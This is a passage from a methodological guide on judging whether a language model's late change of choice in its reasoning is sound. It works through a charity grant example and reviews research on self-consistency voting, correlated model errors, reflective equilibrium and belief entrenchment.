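The reviewer should write down the aim before reading the late passage, to avoid being tempted to widen the aim until the passage fits. Sometimes the stated aim is incomplete. For example, the charity may also care about fairness between districts but have left this out of the prompt. It would then find "the other district has never had a clinic" persuasive, and should add fairness to the prompt and run it again.

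### Was it already counted?

A model can present an old point as a new one, so the reviewer should search the earlier text for the same fact in other words, such as "the premises are uncertain" or "renewal carries some short-term risk". The charity finds nothing like this in the lease trace. Its resampling is also consistent with the lease being new, since only 1 of the 14 continuations that never mentioned the lease chose B. Neither result rules out that the model had already used the lease without writing about it.

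In the signal trace, "bold" seems to mean opening a clinic where there is none. The model had already counted the lack of a clinic in favor of B. Unless the signal has some further effect, the model counts the same fact again in the late sentence.

### Is it weighty enough?

To answer this, the charity needs to estimate roughly how much the consideration changes the outcome. Suppose either clinic treats 200 patients a month while open, and the new one would take three months to open.

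| Grant and circumstances | Months open in the year | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| A, and the landlord renews | 12 | 2,400 |
| A, and the clinic closes when the lease ends | 4 | 800 |
| A, and the clinic moves, closing for one month | 11 | 2,200 |
| B | 9 | 1,800 |

If q is the chance that the existing clinic closes when its lease ends, and it otherwise stays open all year, Grant A treats 2,400 − 1,600q patients on average. That is fewer than Grant B's 1,800 when q is above 37.5%. If q is lower, the lease is still a valid consideration that the model had missed, but it doesn't justify choosing B. If the clinic could move within a month, A would be better even if the landlord were certain to refuse a renewal.

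The charity doesn't yet know q, so it can't tell whether the lease matters enough. Calling the landlord would help more than another hundred traces. The charity could also offer Grant A on condition that the clinic secures its premises, an option that wasn't in the prompt.

The signal adds no patients to either total, so it is irrelevant to this aim. The model would have needed another reason to choose B.

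### How a valid consideration can make the choice worse

A model may find a real problem with one option without checking whether the other has the same problem. The new clinic needs a building too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that finding one delays its opening by another three months. Grant B would then treat 1,500 patients on average instead of 1,800, and q would have to be above 56% for B to be better. If q is 45%, a model that considers only the lease switches to B, though it would stay with A if it considered both buildings. Before accepting a late change, the reviewer should ask whether the new consideration, even if true, also applies to the other option.

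A model can also reason soundly and then give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines models under repeated pressure to change their answers and has a separate category for traces that reach the right conclusion but end in a wrong answer. A reviewer who approves the reasoning still has to check that the final answer follows from it.

A good decision can turn out badly. If the chance of closure is 60%, B is the better grant even with the possible delay. But the landlord may still renew, in which case A would have treated at least 600 more patients. That outcome wouldn't mean the model's change of choice was drift.

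## Looking for the same consideration in independent traces

Most of what the charity knows about the lease sentence comes from one trace and its continuations. It also has 20 fresh runs of the same prompt, 15 ending on A and 5 on B, but it has only counted their choices. Reading them could show whether the model finds the lease regularly or found it once by luck.

Convergence is agreement between traces generated independently from the same prompt. Traces can converge on a choice or on a consideration, and either can happen without the other. Ten traces might all choose B, half because of the lease and half because the other district has no clinic. Ten others might all mention the lease but split between the grants, because some assume the landlord will renew.

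To judge a late change, the charity needs to count how many traces raise each consideration. Counting choices only measures the model's overall leaning, which the charity already knows. If the lease comes up in several traces, the wording of one trace can't fully explain why it came up.

### Extracting and matching considerations

The reviewer first reads a few traces and lists the considerations in them. Each entry should give the fact, the option it favors and how it bears on the stated aim, such as "the lease ends in four months, so the existing clinic's patients may lose it, which counts against A". A person or a second model then marks which entries each trace contains. As with the search for the point of change, this labeler shouldn't see the outcome, and a second labeler should independently mark some of the same traces.

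Many matching errors come from entries that are too broad or too narrow. With the entry "Risks to the existing clinic," labelers would count a trace about the lease and a trace about a retiring doctor as agreeing. If the entry were "The lease ends in four months," they might miss a trace that calls the premises temporary. A trace can also mention the lease while summarizing the prompt and draw no conclusion from it, so labelers should count the lease only where the trace uses it as a reason.

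A quicker method is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The more similar two embeddings are, the closer their similarity score is to 1. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used these scores to measure how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

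Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the random pairs answered different prompts, so almost any two responses on one subject would look similar by comparison. Using responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected, they compared pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some of the sameness is real. The current version of that paper acknowledges that its random pairs are not a matched baseline. In the charity example, a trace about the lease and a trace about the signal could score 0.8 simply because both discuss the same two clinics.

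Labelling the ideas avoids this problem, but responses that list several ideas can distort the results. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each of 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and 23 other comparisons appeared in fewer than seven responses each. Excluding the 132 responses that offered several comparisons instead of one reduced the effective number of comparisons (the number of equally common comparisons that would give the same spread) from 6.2 to 1.9. Similarly, a trace that begins by listing every factor the model might consider will match almost any entry on the charity's list.

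Two readers label the charity's 20 fresh runs.

| Considerations the trace uses | Traces | Ending on B |
|---|---|---|
| Lease only | 2 | 2 |
| Lease and signal | 2 | 2 |
| Signal only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 11 | 1 |

The lease appears in 4 of the 20 runs, and all 4 end on B. If the lease had no connection with the choice, all 4 would end on B about once in 970 times. The signal appears in 7 runs. Only 2 of those end on B, which is the most likely number if the signal has no connection with the choice, and both also use the lease.

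The signal is still the more common of the two, so a reviewer who ranked considerations by frequency would put it first. A high frequency shows that the model readily produces an argument. The argument may be sound, or the model may have seen many texts that praise bold choices.

### Voting on the choice

Most research on repeated traces counts answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced the standard method, which is to prompt a model to reason in steps, sample several traces instead of the single greedy one, and return the most common answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 traces raised one large model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

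Voting can work even when most traces are wrong. If 30% of traces reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. The charity's model has only two options, so all wrong traces pick the same one, and voting works only if more than half the traces are right.

With enough traces, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examined 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems but was the most common answer for 45%, a figure that hardly changed after the first 64 answers. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's success depended on the wrong answers differing from one another.

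If the most common answer is wrong, adding traces makes the vote more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote over 64 traces with a single trace. According to Althoubi's summary of the results in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), voting lowered accuracy on 57% of graduate-level science problems for one small model and 66% for another.

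Althoubi then tested whether written reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. He ran two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions with reasoning on and off, taking eight answers to each question. For each question, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, nₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer appears, and the sum covers all the wrong answers. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 38% to 51% on competition mathematics and from 65% to 77% on science questions. The average also rose in all nine comparisons that he could restrict to questions both modes often got wrong.

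Reasoning also made errors rarer. The average share of questions that got mostly wrong answers fell from 37% to 14%. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting corrected about the same fraction of the remaining errors on mathematics with or without reasoning. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, after correction for the number of tests.

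### The jury theorem and shared error

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) dates to 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: an odd number of voters choose between two options, each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, about 83% in a group of 21, and about 98% in a group of 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

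Shared errors break the last assumption. *Odds Law* (2026) collects everything the voters have in common into one factor, S, and lets p(S) be each voter's chance of being right once S is fixed. As the number of voters grows,

chance that the majority is wrong → chance that p(S) is below ½

If shared circumstances only add noise, the majority can still find the right answer, but it takes more voters. In cases where they make each voter less than 50% likely to be right, adding voters doesn't help. The charity's traces all share a prompt and a model. If the prompt leaves out the landlord's plans, voting can't supply them, no matter how many traces there are.

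### How many independent traces 20 are worth

The usual correction for shared error comes from survey research, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. It converts n correlated traces into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two traces' success on the same case, measured across many cases. With 20 traces and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 20 / 6.7, or about 3. It can never exceed 1/r.

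| Correlation | 5 traces | 20 traces | 100 traces | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

This is compatible with the binomial intervals that the charity has used for its samples, which treat 20 traces as 20 independent observations. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions on the same mathematics problems and found that a problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, with a correlation of about 0.0007. Runs are therefore close to independent once the prompt is fixed, and each one adds information about how often the model chooses B.

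The correlation arises because some problems are easier for a model than others. For two Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61. Ten thousand attempts at each problem therefore gave about as much information about the model's average accuracy as two independent attempts. In the charity's case, more runs can show more precisely which way the model leans, but they can't show whether that leaning is right.

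The correlation can be higher still when a model rates or classifies. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten ratings give only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models stand in for human voters, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of the voters. Using five runs instead of one did not detectably change the errors for the worst-represented group.

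The effective number describes how precisely traces estimate an average, but it doesn't determine how often their majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains this with the example of voters who sometimes all copy one answer. Suppose each trace is right 70% of the time and the correlation between traces is 0.3. If all the traces copy one answer in 30% of cases and err independently in the rest, the majority of a very large number of traces is right 91% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1). If traces are instead right 95% of the time on half of the cases and 45% on the other half, the average and the correlation are almost the same, but the majority is right on only half of the cases, less often than a single trace.

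A reviewer therefore needs to know which error the traces share. In the charity's fresh runs, the obvious candidate is overlooking the lease, since 16 of the 20 never use it. All 15 votes for A come from those 16 runs. No run weighed the lease and still preferred A, so the majority provides little evidence against the lease.

### Traces from other models

Asking different models should help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared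 more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size.

Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and unrelated people would also tend to pick those. But for a vote, it doesn't matter why errors coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares nine models' judgments of texts with the majority label of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine are worth about two independent judges.

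*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can discard correct answers. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Other models are more useful for finding considerations than for voting. If a second company's model also mentions the lease, the charity can be fairly confident that the point isn't peculiar to one model. If it mentions something new, such as the cost of equipping a clinic, the charity can check that against the aim in the same way. Neither use requires the models' errors to be independent.

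### The same model with and without reasoning

A model's choices and stated reasons can change at different rates when its reasoning mode changes. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios in two modes. "Thinking" mode used a light reasoning setting. "Instant" mode turned reasoning off, except in Gemini, where Madur could only set it to the minimum. The models answered every scenario three times in each mode, each time choosing yes or no and selecting one of six labels for the ethical framework behind the choice. The table compares the majority answers in the two modes.

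| Model | Choice flipped | Framework label changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

In every model, the label changed more often than the choice. Part of the difference is probably due to the format, because the label had six options and the choice had only two. Some of it is noise, since even within one mode, a model's three choices disagreed on up to 7 scenarios and its three labels on 4 to 22. The models also did very different amounts of reasoning when "thinking" (last column), so the table can't be used to rank them by how much reasoning affects them.

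The labels are the models' own descriptions of their reasons. As a rough check, Madur counted words associated with each framework in the reasoning that the providers released. For three models, the framework whose words appeared most often matched the label at least 90% of the time. For Claude, it matched 24% of the time, but only 25 of its traces contained any such words. A framework is also much broader than a consideration, so one trace labelled "utilitarian" could rest on the lease and another on travel times.

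Madur also examined whether different models agree more when they reason. In instant mode, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed in instant mode and 6.7 in thinking mode. Agreement rose on 10 of these scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7.

Madur calls this result directional rather than confirmed. Its p-value is 0.026, but the study makes about 20 comparisons, and the result is not significant after correcting for them. A second measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.08 to 0.23, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36. Three of the 21 scenarios are versions of one case, but grouping them changes little.

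Madur selected the 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed in instant mode, which also makes a rise in agreement more likely. If chance caused some of that disagreement, it would tend to fall when measured again, even if reasoning had no effect. On the other 79 scenarios, agreement could only stay the same or fall. In four of them, one model broke with the rest in thinking mode, which removed 16 agreeing pairs, compared with about 27 gained on the disputed scenarios. Over the full set, the second measure barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.79. Since the scenarios have no validated answers, a real increase in agreement could also mean that the models converged on worse answers.

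### When a good consideration is rare

The main objection to using convergence is that a good discovery may be rare. Most traces will miss a point that takes careful reading to notice, so a reviewer who trusts the majority will reject the traces that found it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change away from the majority's answer an override, and counts overrides that correct a wrong answer separately from those that replace a right answer with a wrong one. A charity that never accepted an override would avoid the second kind, but it would also keep every wrong majority answer.

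It can avoid that by measuring two rates separately: how often traces find the consideration, f, and how often they choose B once they have it, b₁. With b₀ as the share choosing B among traces that don't have it,

overall share choosing B = f × b₁ + (1 − f) × b₀

For the lease, this is 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.0625, which gives the 25% the charity observed. B is uncommon mainly because few runs find the lease.

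| | Lease | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that use it | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 95% interval | 6% to 44% | 15% to 59% |
| Of those, ending on B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 7 |
| 95% interval | 40% to 100% | 4% to 71% |
| Ending on B without it | 1 of 16 | 3 of 13 |

The model occasionally finds the lease, and then it switches away from A. It raises the signal more often but usually stays with A. This fits the earlier experiments, in which deleting the lease sentence affected the choice and deleting the signal sentence had no detectable effect.

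Four out of four is a small sample, and the true rate is probably below 100%. Of the 20 continuations the charity generated from just after the lease sentence, 16 (80%) ended on B. If that is the true rate, four out of four would happen 41% of the time. Some of the four might also have ended on B without the lease because, as in the earlier continuations, reasoning that already leans against A may be more likely to bring up the lease.

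A rare consideration can also be a mistake. If the model misread the lease as ending in four weeks in one trace, the other traces probably wouldn't repeat the error, so the evaluator checks a consideration against the prompt before counting how many traces include it.

The number of traces that must raise a point before the charity acts on it should depend on how harmful a mistake would be. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies this idea to panels of models, choosing the number of votes needed for approval according to the harm from a false acceptance and from a false rejection. A call to the landlord takes a few minutes, while overlooking the lease could leave hundreds of patients without treatment, so one trace that raises the lease is enough to justify the call, even if the other 19 choose A.

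A consideration may also be too rare to appear in the fresh runs. If the model finds it in a share f of traces, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 5%, 20 runs will all miss it 36% of the time, and the charity would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating b₁ from ten such traces would take about 200 runs, so giving a consideration this rare to new runs takes fewer runs than waiting for the model to find it.

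## Seeing whether the new preference survives further reflection

Both of the charity's traces end soon after the model moves to B, so the model had little chance to reconsider. A choice is stable if the model still makes it after reasoning further and considering the best arguments against it. The charity can test this by extending the traces.

### Continuing the trace

The charity cuts each trace just before the final answer, so that the model has no stated choice to defend. It samples 20 continuations in each of two conditions, with up to 1,000 more tokens of reasoning. In the control, the model continues from the cut. In the challenge, the charity adds the strongest argument it can find against the late reason, then asks the model to write the best case for A (the option it abandoned) and the best case for B before it chooses.

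The charity responds to the point about the lease by arguing that nothing in the prompt suggests the landlord will refuse to renew, and that a new clinic will need premises too. It responds to the point about the signal by arguing that the trace contains no mention of who would receive the signal or of any patient who would benefit. The charity adds no facts about the case, because a new fact could be a good reason to choose differently. It also avoids phrases such as "are you sure?", since a model may give up a right answer just because a user objects.

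| Number choosing B, out of 20 | Lease trace | Signal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Without further reasoning | 16 | 12 |
| After more reasoning, no challenge | 16 | 11 |
| After the challenge | 17 | 9 |

After the challenge, the lease trace still leads to B in 17 of 20 continuations (95% interval 62% to 97%) and the signal trace in 9 of 20 (23% to 68%). The rest revert to A. If the two traces were equally stable, a gap this wide would appear in about 1 in 50 comparisons. But the model was already close to evenly split on the signal trace before the challenge, when 11 continuations led to B. The fall to 9 could easily be chance, and the challenge may have changed nothing.

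The charity records the choice at the end of the extra reasoning, because an answer forced immediately after a challenge can be misleading. For example, models have repeated an inserted false claim when forced to answer immediately, but corrected it when allowed to continue.

Someone should also read the continuations that revert to A. If a continuation reverts because the new clinic also needs a building, the model has responded to a valid consideration. A high reversion rate counts against a late change only if the arguments behind the reversions are weak.

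### Deciding when to stop

A reviewer who keeps asking for another round until the model gives the expected answer, then stops, will conclude that the answer is stable whether or not it is. The reviewer should therefore set the stopping rule before the test. The charity might stop after two consecutive rounds in which no new valid consideration appears and the share choosing B stays roughly the same, with a limit of six rounds. With 20 continuations, a change of three or four is within chance and should count as roughly the same. Every round should include an argument for each grant, so that neither gets an extra turn.

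As a model keeps reflecting, it may switch from B to A and back to B based on the same considerations. A reviewer can check for this by recording the model's choice and the considerations behind it after each round. If the model returns to an earlier choice based on the same considerations as before, its reasoning may have cycled.

Random choices can also produce such returns. But if each round's choice were an independent draw, consecutive rounds would differ at most half the time on average. Suppose the 20 continuations run for six rounds each, giving 100 pairs of consecutive rounds, and the choice differs in 80 of them, which is far too many for independent draws. The model probably follows whichever argument it read last, or has no settled way to weigh the considerations. Further rounds are unlikely to settle the choice, but a new fact, such as the landlord's plans, might.

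### Why surviving reflection should count

The idea that reflection can justify a judgement has a well-known source in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept by bringing the two into agreement. When a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep.

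John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its end point reflective equilibrium, in which a person has adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. He later distinguished a narrow version, in which people only make the views they already hold consistent, from a wide one, in which they also consider rival views and the arguments for them. Letting the model continue by itself resembles the narrow version, while asking it for the best case for A brings it closer to the wide one.

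In the lease trace, the charity's principle is to treat as many patients as possible this year, and the model first judges that the clinic with the good record should get the money. The lease shows that the two may conflict, and switching to B is one way to resolve the conflict. The signal trace relies on something like "prefer bold grants", a principle the charity never accepted.

Someone's views can agree with each other and still be false. Critics of Rawls, including Richard Brandt, objected that people can bring their prejudices into agreement too.

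On ideal-reflection accounts of value, what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned well. In Peter Railton's version, it is what this idealized self would want her actual self to want. If these accounts are right, a late change in preference is an improvement when it moves the choice closer to the one ideal reflection would reach. A few extra rounds of reflection give a rough idea of what that choice might be.

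David Sobel raised a difficulty for such accounts in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To compare two lives properly, the idealized person would need to know what each is like from the inside. If she experiences them one after the other, the first may change how she responds to the second. Her final preference could then depend on the order, and it is hard to say which order is right. Forgetting each life before starting the next would avoid this, but then it is unclear how she could compare them at the end.

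The charity can also vary the order of the arguments in a model's reflection. The model wrote the case for B last in half of the challenge continuations and the case for A last in the other half.

| Continuations choosing B | Lease trace | Signal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Case for B last | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Case for A last | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In the lease trace, the order of the cases makes almost no difference. In the signal trace, the model mostly sides with the case it wrote last. A gap of 7 to 2 would appear about 7% of the time if order had no effect, so the charity needs more runs to be sure. If the gap persists, reflection on the signal trace has no single endpoint.

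### Stability and entrenchment

A preference can also survive reflection because the reflection is one-sided. A model that has moved to B may keep producing reasons for B, so each extra round makes the choice look more secure. This is called entrenchment, which means that the model moves further toward its initial leaning in a way an observer could predict from that leaning alone. Entrenchment could explain why the model stays at B after the late change, but it cannot explain the change itself, since both traces leaned toward A and then moved away from it.

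Psychologists have found a similar effect in people. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 psychology students read cards that each described a fictitious person in four or eight adjectives. The students rated how much they liked each person on a scale from −7 to +7. For each student, the researchers then picked four people the student had moderately liked or disliked. The student read each card again, handed it back, spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire, and then rated the person again.

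Ratings became more extreme in their original direction 52.3% of the time after thought and 39.1% of the time after distraction, though the students had learned nothing new about the person between ratings. The difference came from the cards with four adjectives, since thought and distraction had virtually the same effect when there were eight.

Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that people invent further details that fit their first impression, which is easier when they know less. Their evidence for this is indirect. The students who had been thinking about the person did not list more thoughts that fitted their first impression than the others did, although Sadler and Tesser had found such a difference in an earlier experiment. Tesser and Cowan suspect that the list was a poor measure, partly because the students had unlimited time to write it.

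Later researchers proposed other mechanisms. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that repeatedly expressing an attitude, even silently, makes it more extreme. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, explored a metacognitive account, which considers how people regard their thoughts as well as how many they have. Something similar to either mechanism could occur in a trace that keeps restating "B is better".

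*Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change* reports results that conflict with Tesser's explanation and suggest that the effect is neither very general nor very strong. How people think may also matter. Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, found that mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing reasons made them slightly less so. These findings are a reason to make the model argue for A instead of just giving it more room to think, though they don't show that language models behave in the same way.

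### Revisions that an observer can predict

To detect entrenchment, researchers can use a rule from probability theory that your current estimate should equal the average of the estimates you expect to have after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the charity thinks there is a 40% chance that the existing clinic will close, and it is about to call the landlord. It expects the call to raise the probability to 70% or lower it to 10%, with equal chances. The average is 40%, the charity's current estimate. If the average were 60%, the charity would already have reason to believe 60%.

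This is the martingale property. A rational reasoner may expect to change its mind, but it cannot predict in which direction it will move on average. If b is the probability it now gives to some claim and Δb is the next change, then

expected Δb, given b = 0

for every value of b. The share of continuations that choose B always has this property, however badly the model reasons, so a test of rationality has to use the probability that the model expresses, or that a reader finds in its text, at two different points.

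He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a measurement. They take many questions, record b and Δb for each, and fit a straight line that predicts Δb from b. The slope of that line is the Martingale Score, M:

M = Σ(b − average b)(Δb − average Δb) / Σ(b − average b)²

For a reasoner with the martingale property, the slope should be zero. The expected change Δb is zero at every starting probability b, so the covariance of b and Δb, which the numerator estimates, is also zero. A positive slope means higher starting probabilities tend to rise relative to lower ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move back toward the middle of the group.

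Here is an invented example with five grant decisions, where b is the probability that the newer clinic is the better choice.

| Decision | First probability | Later probability | Change | Distance of the first from its average | Distance × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.20 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 | 0 | 0 |
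| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.04 | +0.40 | 0.016 |

The average change is zero, so the top of the fraction is the sum of the last column, 0.040. The squared distances add up to 0.40, so M is 0.10. If one decision starts 10 percentage points higher than another, its probability tends to change by 1 point more. With only five decisions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.21, so the pattern could still be due to chance.

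### How entrenched models are

He and colleagues used forecasting questions from two prediction sites, value-laden claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept papers for a machine-learning conference. They tested six models with three prompts: one with no special instruction, one asking the model to think critically, and one asking it to argue only for its existing belief. This gave 54 combinations of source, model and prompt in which the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought). GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

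The score was positive in 51 of the 54 settings, and 48 of those 51 scores were individually significant. All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which the model was prompted to argue only for its existing belief, which is where one would least expect them.

The average score was 0.103 on value questions and 0.037 on forecasting. These are slopes for a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up. If the slope stayed the same over five steps, a belief that started 10 points above average would end about 16 points above on a value question and 12 on a forecast. For paper reviews, He and colleagues report 0.086, but this matches the average of their scores' absolute values. The signed average is 0.057.

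The instruction to think critically made little difference to the average score across all the experiments, which was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no special prompt. In another test, two copies of a model debated each other. Debate showed less entrenchment overall than chain of thought, but the results varied by subject. Debate scores averaged −0.01 on forecasting, 0.07 on value questions and 0.14 on paper reviews, so debate looks better on the first two and worse on the third. A reviewer can't assume that asking for the best case on each side removes entrenchment.

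He and colleagues tested whether entrenchment is associated with worse answers by comparing the size of the Martingale Score with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A lower Brier score is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. In the chain-of-thought forecasting settings, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. Each data point is a whole setting with more than 100 questions, so the result links entrenchment to worse forecasts across settings, not for individual beliefs.

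He and colleagues sometimes describe this link as causal, but they compared settings and adjusted for differences between them, so other causes remain possible. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The value questions have no answer key, and the charity's decision is more like those questions than like a forecast, so the evidence that entrenchment does harm is weakest for decisions like the charity's.

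DeepSeek R1, the only model in the main comparison trained to write long reasoning traces, was significantly less entrenched than the others. The study by He and colleagues did not examine such models systematically, so its averages may overstate entrenchment in current models.

### What the score can miss

The Martingale Score describes a set of cases, so it cannot classify a single trace. In the fifth decision above, the probability rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The model may have found a good reason, or it may only have reinforced its initial view.

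The charity would need many different grant decisions to calculate a useful score. If their starting probabilities were spread out as in the table, and the changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the charity would need about 220 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.10. Running one prompt 220 times would not work, because the starting probabilities would differ mostly by chance.

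Random error in the first probability pushes the slope down. If the first reading is too high by accident, the next one will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have moved back. With independent errors in the two readings,

measured slope = (M × V − E) / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true starting probabilities and E is the variance of the error in the first reading. In the five decisions, V is 0.08. If the first reading typically misses by 10 points, E is 0.01, and a true slope of 0.10 shows up as −0.02. Random error of this kind would therefore make the positive scores that He and colleagues found too low.

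A cautious judge can cause the opposite error. If the model's view never changes, but the judge's first estimate is only 90% as far from 50% as that view really is and its later estimate is correct, the measured slope would be 0.11 with no entrenchment. This could have happened in He and colleagues' study, because they asked GPT-4o for its own assessment after each step, so their scores partly reflect how the text affected GPT-4o. Two human evaluators' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each, but this doesn't rule out the error, because the humans and GPT-4o could all have been too cautious at the start.

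The model may also start out too cautious. If it says 60% on questions where its first answer is right 80% of the time, moving toward 80% is predictable and makes its confidence more accurate. You can't tell from the slope alone whether the first belief or the last one is miscalibrated.

A uniform shift doesn't affect the slope either. If further reasoning raised the probability of the newer clinic by 10 points in every decision, the direction would be predictable, but M would be zero. A general pull toward bold options would look like this, and the charity suspects this kind of drift in the signal trace. The average change should therefore be reported alongside the slope.

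### Noticing a possibility for the first time

The martingale property assumes that the reasoner has already considered the relevant possibilities and only changes their probabilities. Finding the lease may not fit that assumption. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes ordinary learning from awareness growth, in which someone considers a possibility for the first time. In ordinary Bayesian learning, she finds out that a claim A is true, and her new probability for any claim B is her old probability for B given A. If she had never considered A, she had no such probability to use.

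They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to see a film, who knows only that it will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If she realizes that the difficulty of the language matters, each of her possibilities splits into an easy and a hard version, which they call refinement. If she realizes that the film could also be a drama, she adds a possibility she had left out, which they call expansion. Considering the lease is also refinement, because it splits "the charity renews the grant" into a version in which the clinic keeps its building and one in which it doesn't.

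The model's awareness could still have grown, even though the lease was in the prompt all along. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision without more evidence or reflection, so even simple absent-mindedness counts as unawareness. If the model needed most of its trace before it could use the lease, its awareness grew during the trace.

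Reverse Bayesianism is, roughly, the rule that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same after such a discovery. Steele and Stefánsson deny that this holds in general, and the lease illustrates why it might not. Before the lease comes up in its reasoning, the model might rate A three times as likely as B to treat more patients. That ratio should fall once the reasoning includes the possibility that A's clinic will close.

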